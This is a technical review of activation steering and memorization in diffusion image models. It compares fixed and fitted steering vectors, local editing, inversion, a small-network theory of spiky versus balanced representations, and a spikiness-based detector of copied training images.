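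On the one-step version of FLUX.1 [schnell], the fixed vector scored 0.108 on directional CLIP and KANSteer scored 0.170. KANSteer also had a lower FID (28.6 against 47.9), so its images were closer to what the model produces from a prompt. Reusing the same KANSteer curves on FLUX.1 [dev] raised directional CLIP from 0.053 to 0.110 and lowered FID from 46.7 to 33.8. On [schnell], however, the curves still left 47% of the variation in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62% for a straight line.

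As the strength of the fixed vector rose, the image typically kept its original attribute and then jumped to the target. Straight hair suddenly curled, and a young face became elderly without passing through middle age. Other concepts hardly responded. At the final stage of the sequence from caterpillar to butterfly, the fixed vector scored 0.012 on directional CLIP, compared with 0.108 for KANSteer, and changed the image less than a third as much. For facial expressions, its score at "neutral" was slightly negative, meaning that the image was moving away from the intended level. The fixed vector did better than KANSteer on a tree in autumn, scoring 0.155 to KANSteer's 0.098.

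These were ordinary prompts for faces, weather and animals, so an image can jump or fail to respond without being memorized. However, none of the ten concepts was an artistic style, and styles may follow straighter paths than ageing or metamorphosis.

### Averages that miss the best vector

Averaging activations may not find a constant vector that produces the desired change, even when one exists. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) directly compares averaged vectors with vectors fitted by optimization. It studies models that were trained further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers score a model's images and adjust its weights to raise the score.

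Meral and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains from RL by adding constant vectors to the blocks of the frozen original model. They computed one set of vectors by running the original and RL-tuned models on the same noisy images and averaging the difference in each block's output. They fitted a second set by starting from these averages and adjusting them, without using the reward, until the steered model's output matched the RL-tuned model's as closely as possible.

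| Model | What the reward measures | Gain recovered by averaged vectors | Gain recovered by fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, RL without a penalty for drifting from the original | Human preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
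| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

Averaging worked moderately well for human preference and badly for text and composition. On the first model in the table, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Rescaling them to the length of the fitted vectors raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted ones. For legible text, a higher strength would not have helped much, because the fitted vectors kept 96% of their gain after Meral and colleagues removed the component that pointed along the averaged ones.

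A likely reason is that an average weights each activation change by its size, whether or not later layers respond to it. In FLUX.1, Butt and colleagues found a few image patches where the block's update was 120 to 160 times as long as at a typical patch. Removing the update at the most extreme 1% of patches left the pictures and their attributes intact. If 0.5% of patches had updates 140 times the usual length and all updates pointed the same way, those patches would supply about 41% of an average over locations, although they contribute nothing visible. A plain mean keeps this contribution, but subtracting activations from images without the concept should cancel much of it, because the extreme patches depend little on the attribute.

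The success of the fitted vectors is surprising, since they are the same for every prompt while the words or objects to be drawn are different each time. The explanation lies in attention. Each image location has a query, a list of numbers that the layer compares with a key for every word and every other location. The better the match, the more the location draws on the content stored there. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, image locations divide their attention between the text and the rest of the image. Let s be the share that one location gives to the text. Meral and colleagues derive that adding the same vector k to every text key changes this share to s′, where

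s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × exp(q·k / √d),

q is the location's query and d is its length. Take two locations that each give 20% of their attention to the text. If the exponent is 1 for one of them, its share rises to 40%. If it is −1 for the other, its share falls to 8%. The vector is constant, but its effect depends on the query, and the content that the location then draws on comes from the prompt. In the real model, normalization makes the shift differ somewhat between words, so the formula is an approximation.

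Meral and colleagues tested this route by making image locations attend to the text keys and content of the unsteered model while leaving the rest of the steering in place. Only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in preference remained. This route does not exist in the cross-attention layers of older models such as Stable Diffusion v1.4, where image locations attend only to text. There, a shift shared by all keys multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels out when the weights are normalized. A vector added to the image activations can still affect different images differently, but the Stable Diffusion 3.5 result does not show how well such a vector would work in v1.4.

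The fitted vectors also allow more freedom than a single steering vector. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 188 of them, because each block output has separate vectors for the conditional and unconditional passes and for the earlier and later sampling steps. The conditional pass and the earlier steps matter most. Vectors fitted only to the conditional pass recovered more of the gain than the full set. The unconditional vectors from the full set, used alone, lowered both rewards tested. This is expected from the guidance formula when both passes move in similar directions.

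Fitting the vectors means steering is no longer training-free. It took 6 to 17 hours per image model on an H100, a data-centre processor, and it needs an RL-tuned model to imitate. Meral and colleagues also trained the vectors from zero, using the reward instead of an RL-tuned model. These vectors improved both rewards they tried slightly more than full RL did, but training took 123 and 183 processor-hours.

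Zhang and colleagues steer with averaged vectors. Given the gap between averaged and fitted vectors on ordinary images, a fitted vector might still change a memorized image when an averaged one fails.

### Edits that spread to other attributes and regions

A steering vector often changes more than the attribute it is named for, as Haas and colleagues' glasses vector did. These unintended changes also tend to grow with steering strength. When Konovalova and colleagues raised the strength of their Snoopy removal from 10 to 25, FID for pictures of ordinary dogs rose from 28.7 to 41.1.

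Edits can spread to other parts of the picture as well as to other attributes. In *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in the U-Net bottleneck that most change a chosen region, such as the mouth. They used the Jacobian of the later layers, a matrix that describes how a small change in the bottleneck activation changes each pixel of the denoiser's output. They kept only the rows for pixels in the mouth to find the directions with the largest effect there. But this doesn't prevent those directions from changing other pixels too, and in one example an edit to the lips also altered the glasses and the colour of the cheeks.

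To address this, they compute these directions for several regions and separate the ones the regions share from the ones specific to a single region. Shared directions produce global changes, such as a change of gender. For a local edit, they use only directions that are specific to the edited region and perpendicular to all the shared ones. They found the directions on one face and applied them to others.

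They measured spillover by dividing the pixel change outside the region by the change inside it. On 5,000 photographs of celebrities edited to smile, the ratio was 4.30 for Haas and colleagues' method, 3.62 for region-based directions without the split and 2.73 with it. Even the best method changed the rest of the picture more in total than the mouth, though the rest of the picture is also much larger. If the region covers a twentieth of the image and the ratio compares ordinary Euclidean lengths, an even change across the image would give a ratio of √19, or about 4.36. A ratio of 2.73 would then mean that a typical pixel inside the region changed about 1.6 times as much as one outside.

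In *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) try to confine an edit to a chosen region by finding the directions that most affect the area outside it and subtracting them from the directions that affect the inside. In a test on 500 faces edited to smile, the average similarity between the edited and original faces, measured with a face-recognition network, was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for Haas and colleagues' method. Their method's total pixel error was slightly larger (5.74 against 5.23, in units of 0.0001), so it did not preserve identity simply by making a weaker edit.

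The method finds no meaningful directions for very small regions, such as a single eye or tooth, probably in part because the bottleneck is coarse. In a face model with 256 × 256 images and an 8 × 8 bottleneck, each cell corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel square, large enough to contain an eye and part of its surroundings. Li and colleagues also expect the method to have no clear advantage for global attributes.

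Neither method trains a network, but both need repeated derivative calculations through the denoiser, which take considerably more computation than recording and averaging activations. The full Jacobian for such a face model would have about 6 billion entries, so Kouzelis and colleagues approximate its main directions without storing it.

Another source of unwanted change is the length of the activation. Adding a vector v at strength a gives

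‖h + a v‖² = ‖h‖² + 2a(h·v) + a²‖v‖²,

where h is now the activation itself. If h has length 10 and the added vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to it, the result has length 11.2. In a U-Net, the length of the bottleneck activation is normally correlated with that of the values carried by the skip connections. Earlier work by Jeong, Kwon and Uh found that breaking this relation causes visible artifacts.

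*GeoNaviDiff* avoids the change in length by rotating the activation. With p the activation scaled to length 1, u a perpendicular direction of length 1, and θ the angle of rotation, the edited activation is

‖h‖ (p cos θ + u sin θ),

which has the same length as h for any θ. To choose the direction, the method borrows from StyleGAN, an older type of image generator in which single channels control narrow attributes. A trained network translates a change in a StyleGAN channel into a rotation of the diffusion model's bottleneck activation, taking account of the image and the noise level.

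On a standard set of face photographs, *GeoNaviDiff* reduced a measure of change outside the edited area from 0.18 to 0.08 and FID from 53.9 to 26.8, compared with Kwon, Jeong and Uh's original method. The two methods differ in several ways, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of keeping length constant. When the researchers added the components one at a time and compared the pictures, rotation mainly helped preserve identity and other attributes. Length may complicate Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the same vector changes a short activation proportionally more than a long one.

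### From one model or target to another

Some steering results transfer well between settings of the same model. Meral and colleagues fitted their vectors on images 512 pixels wide, and at 768 and 1,024 pixels the vectors recovered 92% to 98% of the gains. Transfer to another kind of target is less certain. In one test, Meral and colleagues used versions of FLUX.1 [dev] that were each fine-tuned on ten pictures of a fictional person. Fitted steering vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a small weight update with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. In similar tests with toys and characters, the vectors reproduced the general appearance but missed details such as a toy cat's painted face. Constant vectors seem better at bringing out what a model can already draw than at adding something new.

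The best evidence of gradual control is for artistic style. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) added a small trained module to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the original weights. The module turns the prompt into a short code, typically 16 numbers, and uses it to rescale and shift the channels in the middle and later layers. A single strength setting controls the size of the change, and a schedule suppresses the change early in sampling, when the layout forms. Training used about 250 paintings per style and took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

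The tests covered four styles, including Art Nouveau and the Japanese woodblock style ukiyo-e. In every style, each increase in strength made the images more similar to paintings in that style and less similar to the unsteered images. The same pattern appeared in tests of two styles on SDXL. For Art Nouveau, raising the strength from 0.5 to 1.5 increased the gain in style similarity from 0.015 to 0.036 and lowered similarity to the unsteered images from 0.846 to 0.782.

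This is limited support for smooth steering with a fixed vector, because the module adapts to the prompt and the current activation. When Wu and Summa replaced the module with a single fixed direction extracted from its changes, they got only about 69% of the module's style shift at the same similarity to the original image.

Their curves also average over many images, which can hide abrupt changes. If 100 pictures each jump from photograph to painting at a different steering strength, the average style score rises steadily even though no picture changes gradually. Showing that an individual image changes smoothly requires following that image as the strength increases.

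In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa limit their claims to style. They say that object identity, layout and fine attributes would each need separate tests, and they steer only one attribute at a time. They measure results with CLIP and other automatic scores, without human raters. Their module is built for the normalization layers of U-Nets and would need changes to work in a diffusion transformer. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a transformer, Stable Diffusion 3.5.

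### Inverting a real photograph

A researcher can steer a generated image by starting again from the same noise and adding the vector during sampling. A real photograph has no known starting noise, so the usual approach, according to *SlerpFlow* (2026), begins with inversion, which means finding a noisy state from which the model can reconstruct the photograph. The model then generates from that state under the new condition, using information from the original to preserve its structure.

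Inversion runs the sampling rule backwards. In a sampling step from noise level σ to σ′, the new value y′ is a mixture of the old value y and the denoiser's estimate. Solving for the old value gives

y = (y′ − (1 − σ′/σ) D(y, σ)) / (σ′/σ).

The formula is difficult to solve for y because y is also an input to the denoiser, so it appears on both sides. A common shortcut is to use the denoiser's estimate at the known point, D(y′, σ′), instead.

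The model with two training points, −1 and +1, shows the resulting error. In one sampling step, the noise level halves from 1.25 to 0.625 and the value goes from 1.50 to 1.12. Inverting this step correctly requires the estimate at the noisier point, 0.74, which gives 2 × 1.12 − 0.74 = 1.50. The shortcut uses the estimate at the less noisy point, 0.99, which gives 2 × 1.12 − 0.99 = 1.25. Sampling forward from 1.25 then leads to 0.96 instead of 1.12, so the model does not reconstruct the original value even without steering. Smaller steps reduce the error in each step, but they also require more steps, each of which can add error.

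*FlowBypass* (2026) describes how such errors build up in rectified flow models, such as FLUX.1, which are closely related to diffusion models. It avoids the fully noised endpoint, where the accumulated error is greatest, by switching to generation from an intermediate state. *DirectEdit* (2026) instead aims to reconstruct the original image accurately at every step, and claims to be the first inversion-based editing method to do so.

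Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a faithful edit. Steering alters the noisy image at one step, the denoiser responds to the altered image at the next, and the edited path can drift from the original. *SteerFlow* (2026) treats this drift separately from inversion error and uses a mask to protect the background. *GeoNaviDiff* runs an unedited copy of the photograph alongside the edited one and calculates every change from the unedited copy, so errors in one edit do not affect the calculation of the next.

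Inversion can also show how much steering has disturbed the sampling path. Wu and Summa generated steered images from known noise, inverted them, and compared the recovered noise with the starting noise using cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction. When they steered along a fixed direction strongly enough to produce a noticeable style, the cosine fell below 0.80. At any one steering strength, the cosine had almost no correlation with their perceptual scores, so they treat it as a measure of disturbance and not of image quality.

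When an edit of a photograph fails, the cause may be poor inversion, a poor steering vector or both. Generated images give a cleaner test of steering because the starting noise is known, and running the model from it without steering reproduces the image exactly.

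## Spiky and balanced representations in a small network

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on a denoiser small enough to solve analytically. It has one hidden layer, takes no prompt and handles a single noise level. They find that with few training images, the network has a solution whose weights store the images themselves and whose activations have a few large values (a spiky representation). With many images, it has a solution whose weights store general statistics and whose activations have many moderate values (a balanced representation).

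### The network and its training loss

The network is a denoising autoencoder. Its first layer turns a noisy image into a code, and its second layer turns the code into an estimate of the clean image. The code is the activation of p hidden units. Unit j multiplies each pixel of the noisy image y by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product of y with the unit's weight pattern wⱼ:

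hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · y).

The dot product is large if the image resembles the pattern. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation called a ReLU, switches the unit off if the dot product is negative. Each active unit then adds an output pattern w′ⱼ to the estimate, scaled by its activation:

D(y) = h₁w′₁ + … + hₚw′ₚ.

Training minimizes the denoising error at noise level σ plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay:

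(1/n) Σᵢ E‖D(xᵢ + σε) − xᵢ‖² + λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

Here E is the average over the noise, the columns of W₁ and W₂ are the input and output patterns, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix W.

Weight decay fixes the scale of the code. Without it, a unit's input pattern could be made ten times as large and its output pattern a tenth as large, which would multiply its activation by ten without changing any output image. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that weight decay makes the input and output patterns equal at every stationary point of a linear autoencoder, which has no ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that the patterns were also approximately equal in their ReLU networks, and they made them equal by design for their main experiments.

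### Separable clusters

The theory assumes that the training images form tight clusters pointing in different directions. A dataset is (α, β)-separable if every image in cluster k lies within α‖x̄ₖ‖ of the cluster's mean x̄ₖ, and the cosine between any two cluster means is at most β. The main theorem requires β to be negative, so any two means must be more than 90° apart. A unit whose pattern matches one cluster then has a negative dot product with images from the others, so the ReLU sets its output to zero for those images.

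The more clusters there are, the less they can all point away from each other. If M unit vectors have pairwise cosines of at most β, the squared length of their sum is at most M + M(M − 1)β. Since a squared length is never negative, β must be at least −1/(M − 1). Two clusters can point in opposite directions (β = −1), but β can be no lower than −0.25 for five clusters and −0.02 for 51.

### The block-structured solution

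Zhang and colleagues prove that, for separable data, the loss has a local minimizer (a set of weights that no small change can improve) in which each cluster has its own block of units. They first assume that an image in cluster k turns on all the units in block k and no others. The ReLU then has no effect within the block, and the network reduces to multiplication by a matrix, D(y) = Ay with A = WₖWₖᵀ, where Wₖ holds the block's patterns.

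Because the problem is now linear, it splits into separate problems for the cluster's principal directions. Let s be the mean squared size of the images along one of these directions, measured from zero, and let a be the fraction of the input that the network keeps. The expected error along that direction is

s(1 − a)² + σ²a².

The first term is the part of the image that the network loses, and the second is the noise it lets through. Without weight decay, the best fraction to keep is a = s / (s + σ²). At σ = 0.2, the network keeps 99.8% of the input along a direction with s = 25 and 20% along one with s = 0.01. A block with pₖ units keeps the pₖ strongest directions and drops the rest. With weight decay, the numerator becomes s − λn/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of images in the cluster, and the direction disappears if this numerator is negative.

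The block's weights are therefore

Wₖ = Uₖ Sₖ Oₖᵀ,

where the columns of Uₖ are the principal directions and Sₖ contains the square roots of the fractions kept. Oₖ is a rotation that determines how the block's units share these directions. It cancels out of WₖWₖᵀ, so it affects the code but not the image.

The exact minimizer differs from these blocks by a remainder whose squared size is at most C exp(−cγ²/σ²), where C and c are constants. The margin γ measures how far the units' inputs stay from zero, where the ReLU switches them on or off. If each image is its own cluster and has length 5, the margin is at most about 5|β|/2. For five images that is 0.625, about three times a noise level σ of 0.2. For 51 images it is 0.05, a quarter of the noise level, and the bound is weak, so the theorem is informative for a handful of memorized images but not for hundreds.

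### More units than images

If there are at least as many units as training images, each image can be a cluster of its own. Its only principal direction is the image itself, so one unit is enough. Without weight decay, that unit's pattern is rx, with

r = 1 / √(‖x‖² + σ²),

and any units left over have zero weights.

Suppose the image has length 5, the noise level is 0.2 and the network has 50 units. Then r is 0.1998, and a noisy copy of the image gives its unit an activation of about 5, which varies by about 0.2 with the noise. The other 49 activations are at or near zero. The standard deviation across the 50 activations, which Zhang and colleagues use to measure spikiness, is about 0.70.

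The output is always a multiple of the stored image. In a picture with 1,000 pixels, the noise has a squared length of about 40, and the network removes all but about 0.04 of it, which leaves the picture roughly 4% too bright or too dark. The denoiser that minimizes the training loss over all possible denoisers outputs a weighted average of the training images, and it would have almost no error here. The small network is close enough to that denoiser that Zhang and colleagues can reproduce training images by sampling from a set of such networks trained at different noise levels.

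### Many images in each cluster

If there are far more images than units, the network can't give each image its own unit. Zhang and colleagues model this case with a mixture of Gaussians whose clusters have means μₖ and covariances Σₖ. As the number of images nₖ in a cluster grows, the average of xxᵀ over those images approaches μₖμₖᵀ + Σₖ. The principal directions then describe the cluster as a whole, and they would barely change if its images were replaced with new ones from the same cluster. The block becomes the best linear denoiser with pₖ directions for that cluster.

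Each direction that the block keeps leaves an expected error of sσ² / (s + σ²) on new images. Zhang and colleagues give sσ⁴ / (s + σ²)², which omits the noise that the denoiser lets through. For s = 25 and σ = 0.2, the correct value is 0.04, while their formula gives 0.00006. The mistake affects their bound on the test error but not the weights or the code.

An image now activates the whole block. If an image of length 5 activates all 25 units in a block equally, each entry is 5/√25 = 1, and the standard deviation across the 50 units is 0.50.

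| Units sharing the activation equally | Size of each entry | Standard deviation over 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Standard deviation is an imprecise measure of spikiness because it depends on the length of the code as well as its concentration. For a code of length L shared equally by k of p units, it is (L/√p)√(1 − k/p). With 1,000 units instead of 50, the standard deviation is 0.158 when one unit is active and 0.156 when 25 are, and small variations in length would hide this difference. Dividing the largest entry by the length of the code separates the two cases better, because the results are 1 and 0.2 whatever the size of the network.

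*Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) gives an idea of how much data counts as plentiful by analyzing a linear model that estimates the covariance of its training data and generates new samples from it. The highest cosine between a generated sample and any training sample is 1 when there is one training sample, and the paper's formula for larger sets gives about 0.30 when there are 100. Two models trained on separate data produce similar outputs only once the number of samples is comparable to the number of dimensions. Learning the strongest principal direction takes more than four samples per dimension if the variance along it is 1.5 times the background variance. A model can therefore stop memorizing without having learned the directions that Zhang and colleagues' generalizing blocks contain. Their two corollaries don't cover this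 intermediate case.

### Duplicates among varied images

The third corollary combines the two cases. A cluster of identical copies has only one principal direction, so its solution is a single unit that stores the image. In the same network, clusters of varied images get blocks of principal directions, so the network can memorize some images and generalize on others. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on data with duplicates, they found both patterns among its units.

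Weight decay helps explain why duplication matters. More copies of an image make the condition for keeping its direction, s > λn/nₖ, easier to meet. With 10,000 training images, λ = 0.01 and an image of length 5, the number of copies must exceed 0.01 × 10,000 / 5² = 4. Weight decay would therefore erase a unit that stored this image if the training set had one copy of it, but not if it had five.

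The theorem describes a local minimizer for a given division of the units among clusters. It does not determine how many units each cluster gets, so it can't predict which duplicates a network with too few units will store.

### Experiments on faces and synthetic data

In the clearest experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one small network on five faces from CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, and another on 10,000. They chose the five faces to be clearly separable. At a noise level of 0.2, the first network's patterns looked like the five faces, while the second's showed general features of the dataset. When sampled, the first network produced copies of its training images and the second produced new faces. As predicted, the memorizing network's codes had a few very large entries, while the other network's values were more evenly spread.

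The memorizing network also gave spiky codes for faces it had never seen, and its denoised versions of them resembled training faces. So a spiky code in this network does not show that the input itself was in the training set.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem numerically on synthetic data. They sampled 5,000 points from each of two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with means of length 5 pointing in opposite directions. A network with 50 units learned a denoiser with 25 principal directions for each cluster, and the directions and their strengths agreed with the theorem. To test memorization, they used two points per cluster. The corollary on memorization requires every pair of images to have a negative dot product, but two points from the same cluster have an average dot product of 25 (the squared length of the mean), so this run probably falls outside the corollary.

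The result also held in some cases that violate the theorem's conditions. The 10,000 faces are not separable, but the network trained on them generalized and had balanced codes. Memorization of the five faces became less exact as the noise level rose from 0.2 to 1 and then 5, but the patterns still resembled the training images.

When training images overlap, the memorizing network learns something close to a set of perpendicular patterns that it can combine to build all of them. It does this because storing the images themselves would mix them in the output. For example, if two images had length 5 and a cosine of 0.5, and each unit stored one of them, a noisy copy of the first would give activations of 5 and 2.5, and the output would include some of the second image. Two perpendicular patterns, each 15° from one of the images, give activations of 4.8 and 1.3 and reproduce the first image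 without mixing in the second. These activations are still spiky, but less so than for separable images.

The memorizing and generalizing networks differ in more than the amount of training data. The memorizing runs used a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.01 and 500,000 steps. The generalizing runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.0001 and 40 million steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the contrast remains clear after small changes to these settings, but a run that changed only the number of images would isolate the effect of the amount of data.

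### Memorized images with balanced codes

The loss alone does not make the representations of memorized images spiky. The unit that stores an image of length 5 can be replaced with 25 units, each with the same pattern at a fifth of the strength. Each then has an activation of 1. The loss stays the same because the output is unchanged, since 25 × (1/5)² = 1, and so is the sum of squared weights. The memorized image now has the balanced code from the table, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) make the same observation about replacing one unit with four at half strength in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*.

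Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the solution with one unit per image is one of many, and they attribute networks' tendency to find it to the training algorithm. Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. They argue that this favours solutions around which the loss is smooth when measured weight by weight, and that the loss is smoothest around the solution with one unit per image.

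Zhang and colleagues' main support is *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024), which is about the speed of training, not the choice between equally good solutions. Xie and colleagues showed that rotating the weight space of the language model GPT-2 made Adam much slower, while a rotation provably has no effect on plain gradient descent. They explain Adam's speed by the sum of the absolute second derivatives of the loss. Ignoring the constant contribution of weight decay, splitting a stored image evenly across k units multiplies this sum by k for the first layer's weights, so one unit per image is indeed the smoothest by that measure. But Zhang and colleagues' own proof uses the largest row sum of the second-derivative matrix, and by that measure an even split is exactly as smooth as a single unit.

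*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives better evidence that the choice of optimizer can affect which of several equivalent solutions training reaches. Singh studied losses that depend only on the product of two weight matrices, as in each linear block here, so rotating both matrices together leaves the loss unchanged. Under gradient descent, two runs that start from rotated copies of the same weights always have the same product, but under Adam and RMSProp their products can differ from the first step. In a test of recovering a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements, all four optimizers that respect this rotation symmetry reached errors below 0.3 at their best settings, while none of the five that treat weights separately did. However, Adam tended towards higher-rank solutions, which is not the same as concentrating each image in one unit.

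Zhang and colleagues found one unit per image with RMSProp, Adam and AdamW. All three optimizers rescale each weight separately, so this result does not show whether memorization or this kind of optimizer makes the representation spiky. Plain gradient descent would be a more informative test.

A related experiment suggests that gradient descent may split a pattern across several units. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) trained ReLU networks with a single output to compute a linear function a · x of Gaussian inputs. Two units are enough, one with a pattern along a and one along −a. With four units, no single unit lined up with either direction, but the weighted patterns of units with the same output sign added up to exactly the right one. If the same happens when a network stores an image, the image's code would be spread over several units.

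### How far the ReLU forces an even code

The even spread over a generalizing block depends on the rotation Oₖ, which the linear loss does not determine. Zhang and colleagues choose a rotation that gives every unit in the block an equal share of the cluster's mean. They explain in a footnote that this choice gives the largest margin and simplifies the proof, and that any other rotation has the same loss. The losses are equal only while the ReLU has no effect, so the real network may rule out some rotations.

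The ReLU rules out the most obvious alternative, one unit per principal direction. In a tight cluster, the first direction is close to the mean, so its unit would have an activation near 5. The other units would respond to deviations from the mean, which are negative about half the time, and the ReLU would set the negative values to zero. To avoid this, every unit needs a large enough share of the mean to keep its input positive.

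That share can be small. Suppose the cluster's mean has length 5 and its images vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 24 other directions. At a noise level of 0.2, the noisy deviation in each direction has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224. The block multiplies it by the square root of the fraction kept, √0.2 = 0.447, which returns it to 0.1. A unit with an average activation of 0.3 therefore stays positive about 99.9% of the time. If 24 units average 0.3 each, the last one can average about 4.8, because the squares of the averages must add up to 25. This code comes from a generalizing block, but its standard deviation is about 0.66, closer to the memorized code's 0.70 than to the even code's 0.50.

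More variation within the cluster allows fewer codes. With a standard deviation of 0.33 in each direction, every unit needs a mean activation of about 1 to stay three standard deviations above zero, and 25 units can all reach that only if the cluster mean is spread equally across them. The theorem, however, assumes tight clusters, for which the ReLU allows the most uneven codes.

Other work on nonnegative codes supports the idea that the ReLU restricts the rotation, but not the idea that it favours an even spread. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that a penalty on squared weights doesn't restrict rotations but nonnegativity does. In experiments by Whittington and colleagues, nonnegative units each came to represent one underlying factor, but only with penalties on both activations and weights, and the small denoiser has no penalty on activations.

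The free rotation also causes a problem in the proof. To bound the distance between the constructed solution and the true minimizer, Zhang and colleagues assert that, with the active units fixed, the loss curves upwards in every direction. That can't be true for a block of two or more units, because rotating the block doesn't change this loss. The bound could at best apply to the nearest rotated version of the solution.

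### From a local minimizer to a trained network

Even a correct proof that a local minimizer exists would not show that training reaches it. Tinaz and colleagues describe the training dynamics of nonlinear autoencoders as an open problem. For their simpler task, they prove that training converges with two hidden units whose output weights start with opposite signs. When both weights started with the same sign, which happens in half of random starts, training got stuck.

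*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts the outcome another way, by comparing which solution has the lower training loss. In the small network at σ = 0.2, storing a separable image in its own unit leaves an error of about 0.04. A shared block leaves an error of about 0.04 for each strong direction it keeps, or about 1 if it keeps 25. Memorizing therefore has the lower loss when a network has enough units to store every image. But this comparison does not account for training time. In the larger models that Favero and colleagues tracked, copying began only after a period in which the models had also improved on unseen images.

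## Spiky representations in trained image models

Zhang and colleagues looked for the small network's pattern in three trained models: Stable Diffusion v1.4; DiT-L/4, a diffusion transformer trained on part of ImageNet; and EDM, a U-Net trained on CIFAR-10. In all three, a few channels respond much more strongly than the rest to a memorized image, while the response to a generalized image is more even. The difference is large enough to detect copies. In the small network, the active unit contains the copied image, but this result does not show that the strongly responding channels in the trained models do too.

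### How the detector works

The detector takes a finished image and needs no prompt. It adds a little noise (σ of about 0.17), runs the denoiser with an empty prompt and reads the activation at one layer. For each channel, it keeps only the largest value across all positions in the image. It then computes the standard deviation of these values across channels and flags the image as memorized if it exceeds a threshold.

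Because the detector uses each channel's maximum response, a channel that responds strongly at one spot counts as much as one that responds equally strongly everywhere. Zhang and colleagues report that detection also works without taking the maximum.

The theory does not determine which layer of a deep network to read. For Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues chose a convolutional block early in the half of the U-Net that expands the image. For EDM they chose a layer with an 8 × 8 grid, and for DiT-L/4 they chose block 12 of 24.

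As in the small network, the standard deviation rises with the overall size of the activations. Dividing the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers by their ordinary length gives a ratio that doesn't depend on overall size. If k channels are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is k^(−1/4), which is 1 for one channel and 0.45 for 25. Zhang and colleagues report that this ratio separates the two groups about as well as the standard deviation does, though they give no figures. If so, memorized images produce more concentrated activations, not just larger ones.

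### Accuracy on finished images

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 500 memorized and 500 generalized images from each of Stable Diffusion and DiT-L/4, and on 100 of each from EDM. They compared it with four other methods:

- Wen and colleagues' detector measures how much the prompt changes the denoiser's output.
- Another detector comes from *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024), a study of memorization in the layers that read the prompt.
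- A method based on the extraction attack in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a prompt keeps producing the same image.
- Ross and colleagues' detector uses the local geometry of the score and, like the spikiness detector, needs no prompt.

The first number in each cell below is the AUROC, the probability that a random memorized image scores higher than a random generalized one (guessing gives 0.5). The second is the share of memorized images detected when the threshold is set so that 1% of generalized images are wrongly flagged as memorized.

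| Method | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | DiT-L/4 | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikiness (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.987 / 0.961 | 0.995 / 0.912 | 0.998 / 0.984 |
| Effect of the prompt (Wen and colleagues) | 0.986 / 0.961 | – | – |
| Prompt-reading layers (Hintersdorf and colleagues) | 0.957 / 0.500 | – | – |
| Repeated outputs (Carlini and colleagues) | 0.498 / 0.020 | – | – |
| Score geometry (Ross and colleagues) | 0.956 / 0.915 | 0.971 / 0.528 | 0.713 / 0.013 |

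On Stable Diffusion, detecting copies by spikiness is no more accurate than Wen and colleagues' method, but it takes half the time and works without the prompt. Its advantage is much clearer on the two models that take no text. The only competing method there, which compares repeated outputs, misses about half the copies in one model and nearly all in the other. It probably did badly because it had too few images to compare. It ran for 3.7 seconds, enough to generate only a handful, whereas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 per prompt.

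The test was easier than detecting copies among all of a model's outputs, because for DiT-L/4 and EDM it left out images with SSCD scores between 0.5 and 0.9. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied the same cut-offs to 25,000 images from the same EDM model and counted 2,881 memorized images, 5,104 generalized ones and 17,015 in between. The reported accuracy for EDM therefore applies to about a third of the model's outputs. Some of the remaining images may be partial copies, and others may just be tiny pictures that look alike.

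Copies are also rarer in practice than in a test set where half the images are copies. If one image in 1,000 were a copy, a detector that catches 96.1% of copies at a 1% false positive rate would flag 961 copies and 9,990 other images in every million, so about one in eleven flagged images would be a copy.

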